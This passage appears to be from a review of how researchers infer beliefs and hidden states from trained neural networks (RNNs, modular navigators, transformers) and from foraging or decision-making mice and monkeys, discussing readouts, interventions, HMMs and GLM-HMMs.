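The foraging network imitated agents that had beliefs. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) investigated whether belief-like activity would appear in recurrent networks without such agents to imitate. A recurrent network's activity at each step depends on the new observation and the previous activity. A belief update has the same form, so training could turn the network's update into a version of it. Training doesn't have to do this, because a full belief tracks every hidden state of the task separately, even when the differences between states don't affect future reward.

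The tasks came from experiments with mice. An odour signalled that a drink would arrive between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In Task 1 the drink always came, while in Task 2 it failed to come on 10% of trials. A mouse in Task 2 should gradually lose confidence as it waits. If a fraction F of the possible delivery times has passed without a drink, the probability that one is still coming is

0.9(1 − F) ÷ [0.9(1 − F) + 0.1]

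This starts at 0.90, falls to 0.82 halfway through the possible times, and reaches 0.47 when 90% of them have passed.

Hennig and colleagues trained the networks by temporal-difference learning, which compares successive predictions of future reward. The prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ

where r is the reward, V̂ is the network's estimate of future reward and γ discounts later rewards. Training adjusts the connections to reduce this error. After training, the networks' errors resembled the activity of dopamine neurons in mice. A late drink produced a smaller response than an early one in Task 1, where the drink became more predictable as time passed. In Task 2 it produced a larger response, because by then the drink had begun to look unlikely.

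The researchers then tried to decode an ideal observer's belief from the networks' activity. This belief covered 25 hidden states, which marked time within each phase of a trial in 0.2-second steps. They trained 12 networks of 50 units on each task and measured how much of the variance in the beliefs a linear readout explained in held-out sessions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
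| Task 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Task 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The training signal was a single number at each step, so training did not directly require the network to represent 25 states. Even an untrained network's activity predicts much of the belief (first column), because the network responds briefly to each odour and drink, and the fading response indicates how recently the event happened, as a stopwatch would for the forager. Training accounted for 37% of the variance that untrained activity left unexplained in Task 1, and 44% in Task 2.

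The activity of some untrained networks was even enough to estimate future reward accurately. But when Hennig and colleagues compared how the activity and the beliefs changed over time, only trained networks had dynamics like those of the beliefs. In this experiment, the dynamics distinguished learned beliefs from leftover traces more clearly than the readout did.

The network's activity encoded beliefs only when the network had enough units, although size had no matching effect on how well it estimated future reward. Two networks could thus predict equally well even if the activity of one contained less of the belief, and an observer who saw only the predictions couldn't have told them apart. This resembles the merging of beliefs in Kumar and Pitkow's fitted model, except that here the agent itself may have merged beliefs it didn't need to distinguish.

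All of these beliefs were read from the networks' activity. The networks made no choices that affected what happened next, so an observer would have had no actions to fit with an action-dependent model.

### Two ways of building a navigator

Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, studied networks that act in the firefly task that Kwon and colleagues used for IRC. Each target appeared for 0.3 seconds, 1 to 4 metres away, and the agent had to stop within 65 centimetres of the remembered spot.

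The researchers compared two kinds of agent. In "holistic" agents, a single recurrent module computed both the belief and the action. In "modular" agents, a recurrent module fed into a second module that had no memory, so the agent could build up a belief over time only in the recurrent module. The researchers trained both kinds by trial and error, rewarding them for stopping in the right place without specifying what they should represent.

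Both designs learned the task, but the modular agents learned a more accurate belief. They combined a prediction based on their last joystick command with what they saw, and gave more weight to the more reliable source. The ideal rule, for a simple case with independent errors, is

estimate = K × observed speed + (1 − K) × predicted speed, where K = σₚ² ÷ (σₚ² + σₒ²)

Here σₚ and σₒ are the typical errors of the prediction and the observation. K is 0.8 if σₚ is twice σₒ, and 0.2 if σₚ is half σₒ.

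The weights matter most when conditions change. Suppose the experimenter doubles the sensitivity of the joystick, so a command that used to produce 100 centimetres per second now produces 200. An agent with a K of 0.8 estimates its speed at 180 centimetres per second, so after one second its estimate of its position is off by 20 centimetres. An agent with a K of 0.2 estimates 120 and is off by 80 centimetres, which is more than the radius of the reward zone.

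Zhang and colleagues changed the joystick's sensitivity after training and, in another test, pushed the agents off course. The modular agents coped immediately, as macaques do, while agents with less specialized modules did worse. Both designs had succeeded under the training conditions, so their behavior there showed little of how their beliefs differed. A few trials under new conditions may therefore be more useful for inferring beliefs from behavior than many more trials under the usual ones.

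The researchers decoded these beliefs from the networks' activity with linear readouts of variables such as position. *Recurrent neural networks balance sensory- and memory-guided policies for spatial foraging* describes a related result from a two-dimensional foraging task, in which training produced activity dynamics that performed inference within a trial.

### Belief geometry in transformers

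A recurrent network has to carry some summary of the past from step to step. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can use all the earlier text in its input, so its need for a belief is less obvious. It learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to those numbers.

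In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by small hidden Markov models. Because they knew the generating model, they could calculate what an ideal reader would believe about its hidden state after any sequence. This belief is a filtered estimate, which the reader updates with each new token.

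One of the paper's examples shows how such a belief can contain more than a prediction of the next digit. A process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Two readers know this rule but not where in the cycle they started. One sees "01" and can be certain that a random digit comes next. The other sees "10" and thinks the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, but the first reader is certain that the digit after that will be 0, while the second gives this a 25% chance.

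In the first experiment, the generating model had three hidden states, so a belief about them can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The ideal reader's possible beliefs form a fractal in that triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the transformer's final 64-dimensional activity onto these beliefs, and the mapped points formed the same fractal.

A flexible regression might produce a convincing pattern from almost any data, so they ran several checks. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in held-out data when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the examples. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, which kept the shape of the target but broke its connection to the activity, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

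The second experiment used a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The researchers measured the distance between the transformer's representations of each pair of beliefs. These distances closely tracked the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), but only weakly tracked the differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer's representations therefore distinguished between beliefs even when predicting the next token didn't require it.

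The activity of all layers together represented the 36 beliefs accurately, but the final layer alone did not. The final layer leads directly to the next-token prediction, so before that point a network can discard distinctions between beliefs that don't affect the prediction.

The regression estimated these beliefs from the transformer's activity, with an ideal reader's beliefs as the target. It can show how close the transformer comes to the ideal reader, but it doesn't identify what a transformer with a false model of the process would believe instead. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* inferred a language model's belief from its responses rather than its activity.

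Fitting a hidden-state model to a transformer's output would raise a problem that doesn't arise with the forager. If a transformer learned the three-state process perfectly and an observer fitted an HMM to its text, three latent states would be enough to reproduce the text, but they would correspond to the states of the original process, not to the transformer's beliefs. Those beliefs are probabilities over the three states, and they can differ for almost every sequence the transformer has read. The observer would find them in the fitted model's filtered probabilities. In this case the observer's uncertainty would be the same as the transformer's, because each token the observer sees is also the evidence on which the transformer bases its next belief.

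A language-model agent that uses tools is more like the forager, because it takes actions, such as running a search, and receives results that it did not write. An observer could fit an action-dependent model to the log, with tool calls as the actions and results as the observations. But the agent's earlier steps usually remain in its input, so two moments that share a latent state might still lead to different behavior later, when the agent uses a detail from those steps that the state leaves out.

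### Reading activity and changing it

A successful readout shows that the activity contains information about a belief, but not that the network uses this information. For example, a foraging network could have two units that carry its belief. The first is slightly noisy and controls when the network presses. The second matches the belief exactly but affects nothing else. Regression would rely on the second unit and fit the belief perfectly, even though removing that unit wouldn't change the behavior.

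Matching dynamics are stronger evidence, since incidental information would seldom follow the whole belief update. But the second unit would also pass this test, because it holds an exact copy of the belief.

An intervention can tell the two units apart. If w holds the readout's weights for the belief about one box, the smallest change in activity that raises the decoded belief by d is

z → z + dw ÷ (w · w)

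If a researcher raises the decoded belief of the forager at the 10-second box from 0.3 to 0.5, the theory predicts that the forager's next press will come 3.4 seconds sooner. Changing the idle copy in the two-unit network would not change the timing.

An early press would be weak evidence by itself, because almost any disturbance might trigger one. The researcher should also change the network's activity by the same amount in random directions, and check that lowering the belief delays the press. To separate a belief about food from a general urge to press, the researcher could raise the forager's belief that the other box has food. A forager that expects food there should become more likely to leave, whereas an urge to press would make it press at its current box.

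Networks are well suited to such experiments because a researcher can save the state of the network and its task, then run both forward twice with the same random numbers, once with the intervention and once without. Any difference in the next press must then come from the intervention.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The network may hold the belief in more than one place, so that after one copy is changed, the others still determine its choices. This is a practical concern for transformers like the one with 36 beliefs, where the information was spread across layers. The change may also produce a pattern of activity that never occurs naturally. Rice University's illustration of the foraging study shows all the possible patterns of activity as a cube, and those that follow one sequence of thoughts as a curved ribbon inside it. Pushing the activity in a straight line can take it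 off the ribbon, where the network's response may not reflect how it normally works.

The researcher can also copy in the activity from another moment, when the decoded belief was 0.5, instead of adding a calculated change. The network is more likely to respond normally to a pattern it produced itself. But the two moments may also differ in location, elapsed time or the last colour seen, and copying the activity would bring in those differences too. The best source is therefore a moment that matches the first in everything except the belief. Such matches are possible because two different sequences of coloured cues can end in the same colour after the same wait and still leave the forager with different beliefs.

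## Animals, whose beliefs are unknown

Researchers cannot observe an animal's beliefs directly, and they can record only a small fraction of its neurons. When they fit a hidden-state model to its behavior, they have to judge from indirect evidence whether the model's states correspond to beliefs.

### Waiting and guarding in the two-box task

Kumar and Pitkow fitted their action-dependent model to macaques in the two-box task, again choosing the number of latent states by held-out likelihood. They got the monkeys' locations from an overhead camera.

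Kumar and Pitkow then interpreted the states by examining the fitted transitions. For the "stay" action, some states formed a network that the model tended to enter from other states linked to reward. They interpreted these as "expectant waiting for reward". The states linked to box 1 also had lower entropy, meaning roughly that they were more predictable. The researchers connected this with the guarding they had identified in the video.

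Anyone can watch the video and see whether a monkey is guarding a box, so this interpretation has some outside support. That support is not fully independent, because the locations used to fit the model came from the same video. A monkey that stayed close to box 1 would have produced distinctive states there whatever it expected. Guarding also doesn't establish what the monkey believes, since it might guard a box because it expects food soon or because it likes that spot.

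The "expectant waiting" interpretation has no comparable support, since a monkey that pressed out of habit could produce the same waiting states.

Kumar and Pitkow looked for further structure by multiplying the transition matrices for pairs of actions. In the simplified one-box task, a press followed by a stay leaves the forager in the high state with probability 0.2, while a stay followed by a press always leaves it in the low state. They calculated six such products for the monkey and used software to find groups of closely connected states. Two groups appeared whether the press came before or after the stay. The researchers describe these groups as persistent beliefs about reward. However, neither pressing nor staying changes the monkey's location, so states that represented only location would persist in the same way.

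### Beliefs computed first, strategies inferred afterwards

Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, used latent states for a different purpose. Their monkey moved among three food boxes with noisy colour cues. The researchers built a simulator of the task as they assumed the monkey understood it, and used the simulator to compute beliefs from what the monkey did and saw. Each update has three steps:

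1. Draw many possible states of the boxes from the current belief.
2. Run each one through the simulator with the monkey's latest action.
3. Weight the results by how well they explain the new observation, and estimate the new belief from the weighted set.

The method is useful when a task is too complicated for anyone to write out its transition probabilities. If the monkey had learned the task correctly, its belief about each box behaved much like a timer that ran faster for better boxes.

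The researchers then fitted an HMM to find out whether the monkey changed how it used these beliefs. Each latent state was a policy, with its own probability of each action at each belief.

In Kumar and Pitkow's model, by contrast, the latent state is supposed to stand for the belief itself. The two uses differ in several ways:

| | State as a belief | State as a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Represents | What the animal expects | How it turns evidence or expectations into actions |
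| Changes because of | A press, a cue or the passage of time | Tiredness, satiety or a new approach |
| Example | "Box 1 is probably full" | "Press only when nearly certain" |

Alefantis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated episode that alternated between realistic monkey behavior and random behavior. The method identified the two policies correctly, but this was an easy case because the random agent moved much less coherently. For the real monkey, they allowed three policies and had not yet compared other numbers of policies. Their procedure also favors policies that differ from one another, so it might find several policies in a monkey that had only one.

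An error in the assumed simulator could also create false strategies. Suppose a monkey always presses when its belief reaches 0.7. At first it thinks the mean delay is 20 seconds, so it waits 24 seconds. Later it learns that the mean is 10 seconds and waits only 12. If the simulator uses the correct mean throughout, the computed belief at the press falls from 0.91 to 0.70. The HMM would then tend to infer a switch from a cautious policy to an eager one, although only the monkey's internal model changed.

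### Engaged and biased mice

Strategy states are now common in research on mice, largely because of Ashwood, Roy and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*. They studied 37 mice in the left-or-right pattern task that Mohammadi and colleagues later analyzed, but used only the first 90 trials of each session, when the two sides were equally likely.

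Researchers call the model a GLM-HMM, because each latent state contains a generalized linear model (GLM) of the mouse's choices:

P(right | state k) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−x · wₖ)]

Here x lists the contrast and side of the pattern, a constant for bias, the previous choice, and the side of the previous pattern. The weights wₖ determine how much each matters in state k.

The study addressed why trained rodents sometimes answer wrongly even when the pattern is easy to see. The classic explanation is that they ignore the pattern on a random fraction of trials. In a GLM-HMM, this corresponds to two states in which the chance of a lapse is the same after every trial. With a lapse rate of 20%, runs of lapses would last only 1.25 trials on average.

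For all 37 mice, a model with three hidden states predicted held-out choices better than the classic model. In the "engaged" state, the mouse chose mainly based on the pattern. In the other two, it was biased, toward the left in one and the right in the other. The median stay was 24 trials in the engaged state and 12 or 13 in the biased states. One mouse chose correctly on 80% of trials overall, 90% in the engaged state and about 60% in the biased states.

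The three-state model could have divided a gradual drift in attention into artificial states. To test this, Ashwood and colleagues fitted a model in which the weights changed smoothly from trial to trial. This model predicted every mouse's choices less well than the three-state model did. When they simulated data from a comparable drifting process, the two models scored about equally, so the clear difference for the real mice is good evidence of abrupt changes.

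As an independent check, the researchers compared response times, which the model did not use, and found that they differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice. With thousands of trials per mouse, even a slight difference would be statistically significant, but the most extreme times also consistently came from the biased states. The researchers found sustained states in people too. For 24 of 27 participants who compared moving dots, a model with two or three states explained choices better than the classic model. In the two-state version, however, people were fairly attentive in both states, which differed mainly in bias.

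### Pupils, movement and arousal

In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues studied 13 mice that licked left or right to classify sounds or images. Their model included not responding as a third response. Cross-validation selected three to five states, depending on the mouse. The best model for each mouse predicted 75.7% of choices on average, compared with 78% for the example mouse with four states.

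Every mouse had an "optimal" state, in which it responded correctly to the stimulus, and a "disengaged" state, in which it didn't respond. Ashwood and colleagues had used "disengaged" for mice that kept responding but favored one side. The meaning of "disengaged" therefore depends partly on which responses researchers include in the model.

Hulsey and colleagues then compared the states with pupil size, facial movement and running speed just before each stimulus. Mice were most likely to be in the optimal state when their pupils were medium-sized, and more likely to be disengaged when they were very small or very large. A classifier that used these measures and their recent variability distinguished optimal from disengaged trials with 88% accuracy, and optimal from biased or otherwise suboptimal trials with 78% accuracy.

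The model had no access to these measures, so the match is evidence that the states reflect something real in the mouse. The researchers tested its significance by shuffling the state labels, but this test is too lenient when both signals change slowly. Still, chance drift would probably not produce the same relationship with pupil size in nearly every animal.

However, pupil size is a sign of arousal and is weak evidence of what a mouse expects. For many purposes this doesn't matter. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, for example, uses a GLM-HMM only to find long stretches of trials in which mice performed well.

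### Why engagement is not a belief about the world

An engaged mouse may be sure that the pattern is on the left in one trial and on the right in the next, while its latent state stays the same. The state describes how strongly the evidence affects the mouse's choice, not what the mouse thinks the evidence shows.

A bias is harder to classify, because a mouse might favor the right because it expects the pattern there. For an observer who follows Bayes' rule,

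log odds of right = evidence from the pattern + log[P(right) ÷ P(left)]

In a block where the pattern appears on the right 80% of the time, the last term is log 4, or 1.39. It shifts every judgment towards the right by that amount, however clear the pattern is. If a clear pattern on the left favors left by 50 to 1, a mouse that knows about the block should still consider left 12.5 times as likely as right. A belief about the block should therefore affect choices mostly when the pattern is faint.

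The mice in Mohammadi and colleagues' study did face such blocks, and they had two engaged states that fit this description. In both states the mice gave the pattern a large weight and had a moderate bias, but the biases were in opposite directions. The mice spent about 72% of trials in states whose bias matched the block, and typically took about nine trials from the start of a block to enter one. The two engaged states may well reflect a belief about the block. In the other two states, the mice had strong biases and gave the pattern much less weight, which a belief about the block doesn't explain.

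In the trials that Ashwood and colleagues analyzed, the stimulus was equally likely to appear on either side, so there was no biased block to detect. Four mice that had never experienced biased blocks showed similar states. A mouse could still have believed, wrongly, that the stimulus appeared more often on one side or that the screen was unreliable. But inattention combined with a habit of turning the wheel one way would produce the same choices.

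### States defined in advance as rules

Ebitz, Tu and Hayden (2020), in *Rules warp feature encoding in decision-making circuits*, used an approach between unlabelled states and full Bayesian models. Two macaques chose among three coloured shapes. One of six features, such as magenta or star, earned a reward, and the rewarded feature changed without warning after 15 correct trials.

The researchers gave the HMM one state for each feature. In the "magenta" state, the monkey always chooses the magenta shape. A seventh, "residual" state covers everything else and gives each option a probability of one third. If a monkey chooses a magenta star, it could be following either the magenta rule or the star rule. If it then chooses a magenta circle and a magenta triangle, the star rule can't explain all three choices. The three choices have a probability of 1 under the magenta rule, compared with 1/27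 under the residual state.

The researchers know what each of the model's states means before they fit it, so they don't need a translation table to interpret the states. The model also doesn't assume that the monkey updates beliefs by Bayes' rule or plans ahead. In 73,627 trials, the inferred rule matched the rewarded feature 93% of the time. Some mismatches show that the monkey is following an outdated rule, such as when it keeps choosing magenta after the rewarded feature has changed.

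A rule state is close to a belief that a particular feature earns the reward, but it has no degree of confidence. The model could represent the monkeys' uncertainty only through the residual state, which accounted for a third of trials. Suppose a monkey considers all six features equally likely, chooses a magenta star and gets nothing. This rules out magenta and star, leaving the other four features with a probability of 1/4 each. An option that differs from the magenta star in both colour and shape then has a 1/2 chance of reward, while one that differs in only one has a 1/4 chance.

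Monkeys in the residual state that had just missed a reward chose the option that differed in both respects 94% of the time. Their choices in this state were correct 49% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. So the monkeys seem to have been reasoning about the possible rules in the trials where the model treats their choices as random. A model that kept a probability for each feature could have described this reasoning.

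Ebitz and colleagues also recorded neurons in three brain regions involved in decisions and reward. The HMM's labels explained the neurons' activity better than labels from the usual method, which counts every correct choice in a block as following the rule. In each region, the activity of between 77% and 89% of neurons differed between rules. These percentages may be too high, because a neuron whose activity drifts slowly will differ between blocks for reasons unrelated to the rules. Drift is less likely to explain why the HMM's labels fit better, since it would affect both sets of labels.

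### What monkeys expect and what is true

The best outside evidence on the two-box task comes from Shahidi and colleagues, who recorded from 1,323 single neurons and small groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Mean delays ranged from 10 to 30 seconds and changed without warning between blocks.

The monkeys waited longer after a press that failed. The increase was 10% if they had waited 3 to 5 seconds before the failed press, 28% after 5 to 8 seconds, and 42% after longer waits. If a monkey knew the mean delay, the outcome of a press wouldn't affect how long it should wait before the next one, because its belief returns to zero either way.

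Uncertainty about the delay could explain this. Suppose a monkey thinks that mean delays of 10 and 30 seconds are equally likely. The probability that the mean is 30 seconds rises to 0.57 if the monkey finds the box empty after 4 seconds, and to 0.79 if it finds the box empty after 20 seconds. A failure after a long wait is therefore better evidence of a slow box, and a better reason to wait longer or leave. The monkeys also switched boxes more often after such failures. A hidden-state model for these animals would need states for beliefs about the quality of each box as well as about food. However, the effects were small compared with the ordinary variation in waits. Even when the previous wait was long, a randomly chosen wait after a failure was longer than one after a success only 59% of the time.

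The researchers looked for patterns of neural activity that tracked the time since the last press and the share of recent rewards that came from the current box. This activity, measured before each press, predicted the monkey's next choice and next wait better than the true values of the two quantities did. The true values were better at predicting whether the press would produce food.

One would expect this if the neurons carried the monkey's own estimates, including its errors. The researchers removed activity related to locomotion and found no significant difference in head, arm or eye movements between presses followed by a switch and presses followed by another press at the same box. These checks make movement an unlikely explanation. The activity could still partly reflect a plan to leave or a loss of interest in food, and the researchers didn't alter the activity to see whether the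 monkey's choices changed.

The activity also doesn't show whether the monkeys tracked the probability of food or only time. One pattern rose steadily between presses, as it would for either an internal clock or a belief about food. Comparing activity at the boxes after the same wait could distinguish the two. If the activity represents probability, it should be higher at the fast box once the monkey has learned which box is fast.

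### Changing the task

Shahidi and colleagues also simulated two other foragers. One switched boxes after a certain number of failures and used no information about time or reward rates, while the other used the true probability of food at both boxes. Both divided their presses between the boxes roughly in proportion to the rewards they received from each, a pattern common in real animals. Changing the task can help distinguish such explanations of an animal's behavior if they predict different responses to the change.

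In 2026, Alefantis and colleagues changed the distribution of delays in a three-box task. In one version the delays were exponential, and in the other they clustered around the same means. In both versions, a failed press started a new delay. For a box with a mean delay of 7 seconds, a press after 3.5 seconds succeeds 39% of the time in the exponential version and 3% of the time in the clustered one. A monkey that understood this would wait longer in the clustered version. For the one monkey tested in both versions, the median interval between presses at the fastest box rose from 1.3 seconds in the exponential version to 10.5 seconds in the clustered one.

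The meaning of the colour cue also differed between the two versions. In the exponential version the colour showed how likely food was to have arrived by that time, while in the clustered version it showed how much of the actual delay had passed. The monkey could therefore have learned to wait for a certain colour without learning anything about the delays. The researchers leave fitting POMDPs and semi-Markov models to these data for future work.

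In *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025) tested rival explanations more directly. Eight mice ran along a track between two ports that gave sugar water at a declining rate, and each port replenished when the mouse left for the other. From day to day, the researchers changed how fast that rate declined and whether the track was 1 or 4 metres long. In some sessions they also made the timing of rewards much more variable.

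According to the marginal value theorem, a standard result in foraging theory, an animal should leave a patch when its current reward rate falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. Webb and colleagues compared how well this rule and simpler ones predicted how long a mouse stayed at a port. The table gives the typical error in seconds.

| Model of when the mouse leaves | Regular rewards | Variable rewards |
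|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time | 4.88 | 4.92 |
| After a fixed number of rewards | 6.57 | 7.03 |
| After a fixed time without a reward | 5.86 | 4.67 |
| Theorem with the true rates | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| Theorem with the mouse's apparent assumptions | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| Bayesian estimate of the current rate | not applied | 3.54 |

The mice stayed longer when rewards declined slowly and when the track was long. This counts against a rule of leaving after a fixed number of rewards, which predicts shorter stays when rewards decline slowly. It also counts against a rule of leaving after a fixed time without a reward, since the length of the track would then make no difference.

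Given the true rates, the theorem predicted the direction of these changes but was no more accurate overall than a fixed leaving time. It did better when the researchers allowed the mice to have mistaken assumptions. The mice behaved as if the rewards declined more slowly than they really did. However, the researchers estimated these assumptions separately for each environment from the mice's leaving times, so the model was bound to fit the average times fairly well. A stricter test would estimate the assumptions from behavior at some rates of decline and use them to predict behavior at another.

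The Bayesian model combines what the mouse expects of the environment in general with the rewards it has just received at the current port. The mouse leaves when its estimate of the reward rate falls below a threshold. With variable rewards, this model's squared error was 48% lower than that of a fixed leaving time, compared with 35% lower for the theorem with mistaken assumptions. This is good evidence that mice take account of recent rewards, but weaker evidence that they use Bayes' rule to do so, because none of the simple rules combined the usual leaving time with the time since the last reward.

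*Accumulation of neural state transitions in dorsomedial striatum predicts patch foraging decisions* (2026) gives a reason to test such a combination. In another foraging task, mice decided when to leave a patch mainly by the time since the last reward, but they also adjusted for how long they had been there and how rich the environment was. Neurons in the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in both timing and decisions, changed their firing at characteristic delays after each reward. Their combined activity built up towards a threshold and started again at the next reward.

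Such a signal could track elapsed time or a growing belief that the patch is running out. These two explanations predict different behavior at patches with different initial reward rates. If rewards at a fresh patch arrive at random every 2 seconds on average, there is a 14% chance of a gap of at least 4 seconds before the patch has declined at all. If they arrive every 6 seconds on average, the chance is 51%. A mouse that treated the gap as evidence of decline should therefore give up sooner at the patch with the 2-second average, even if it would lose the same amount by leaving either patch.
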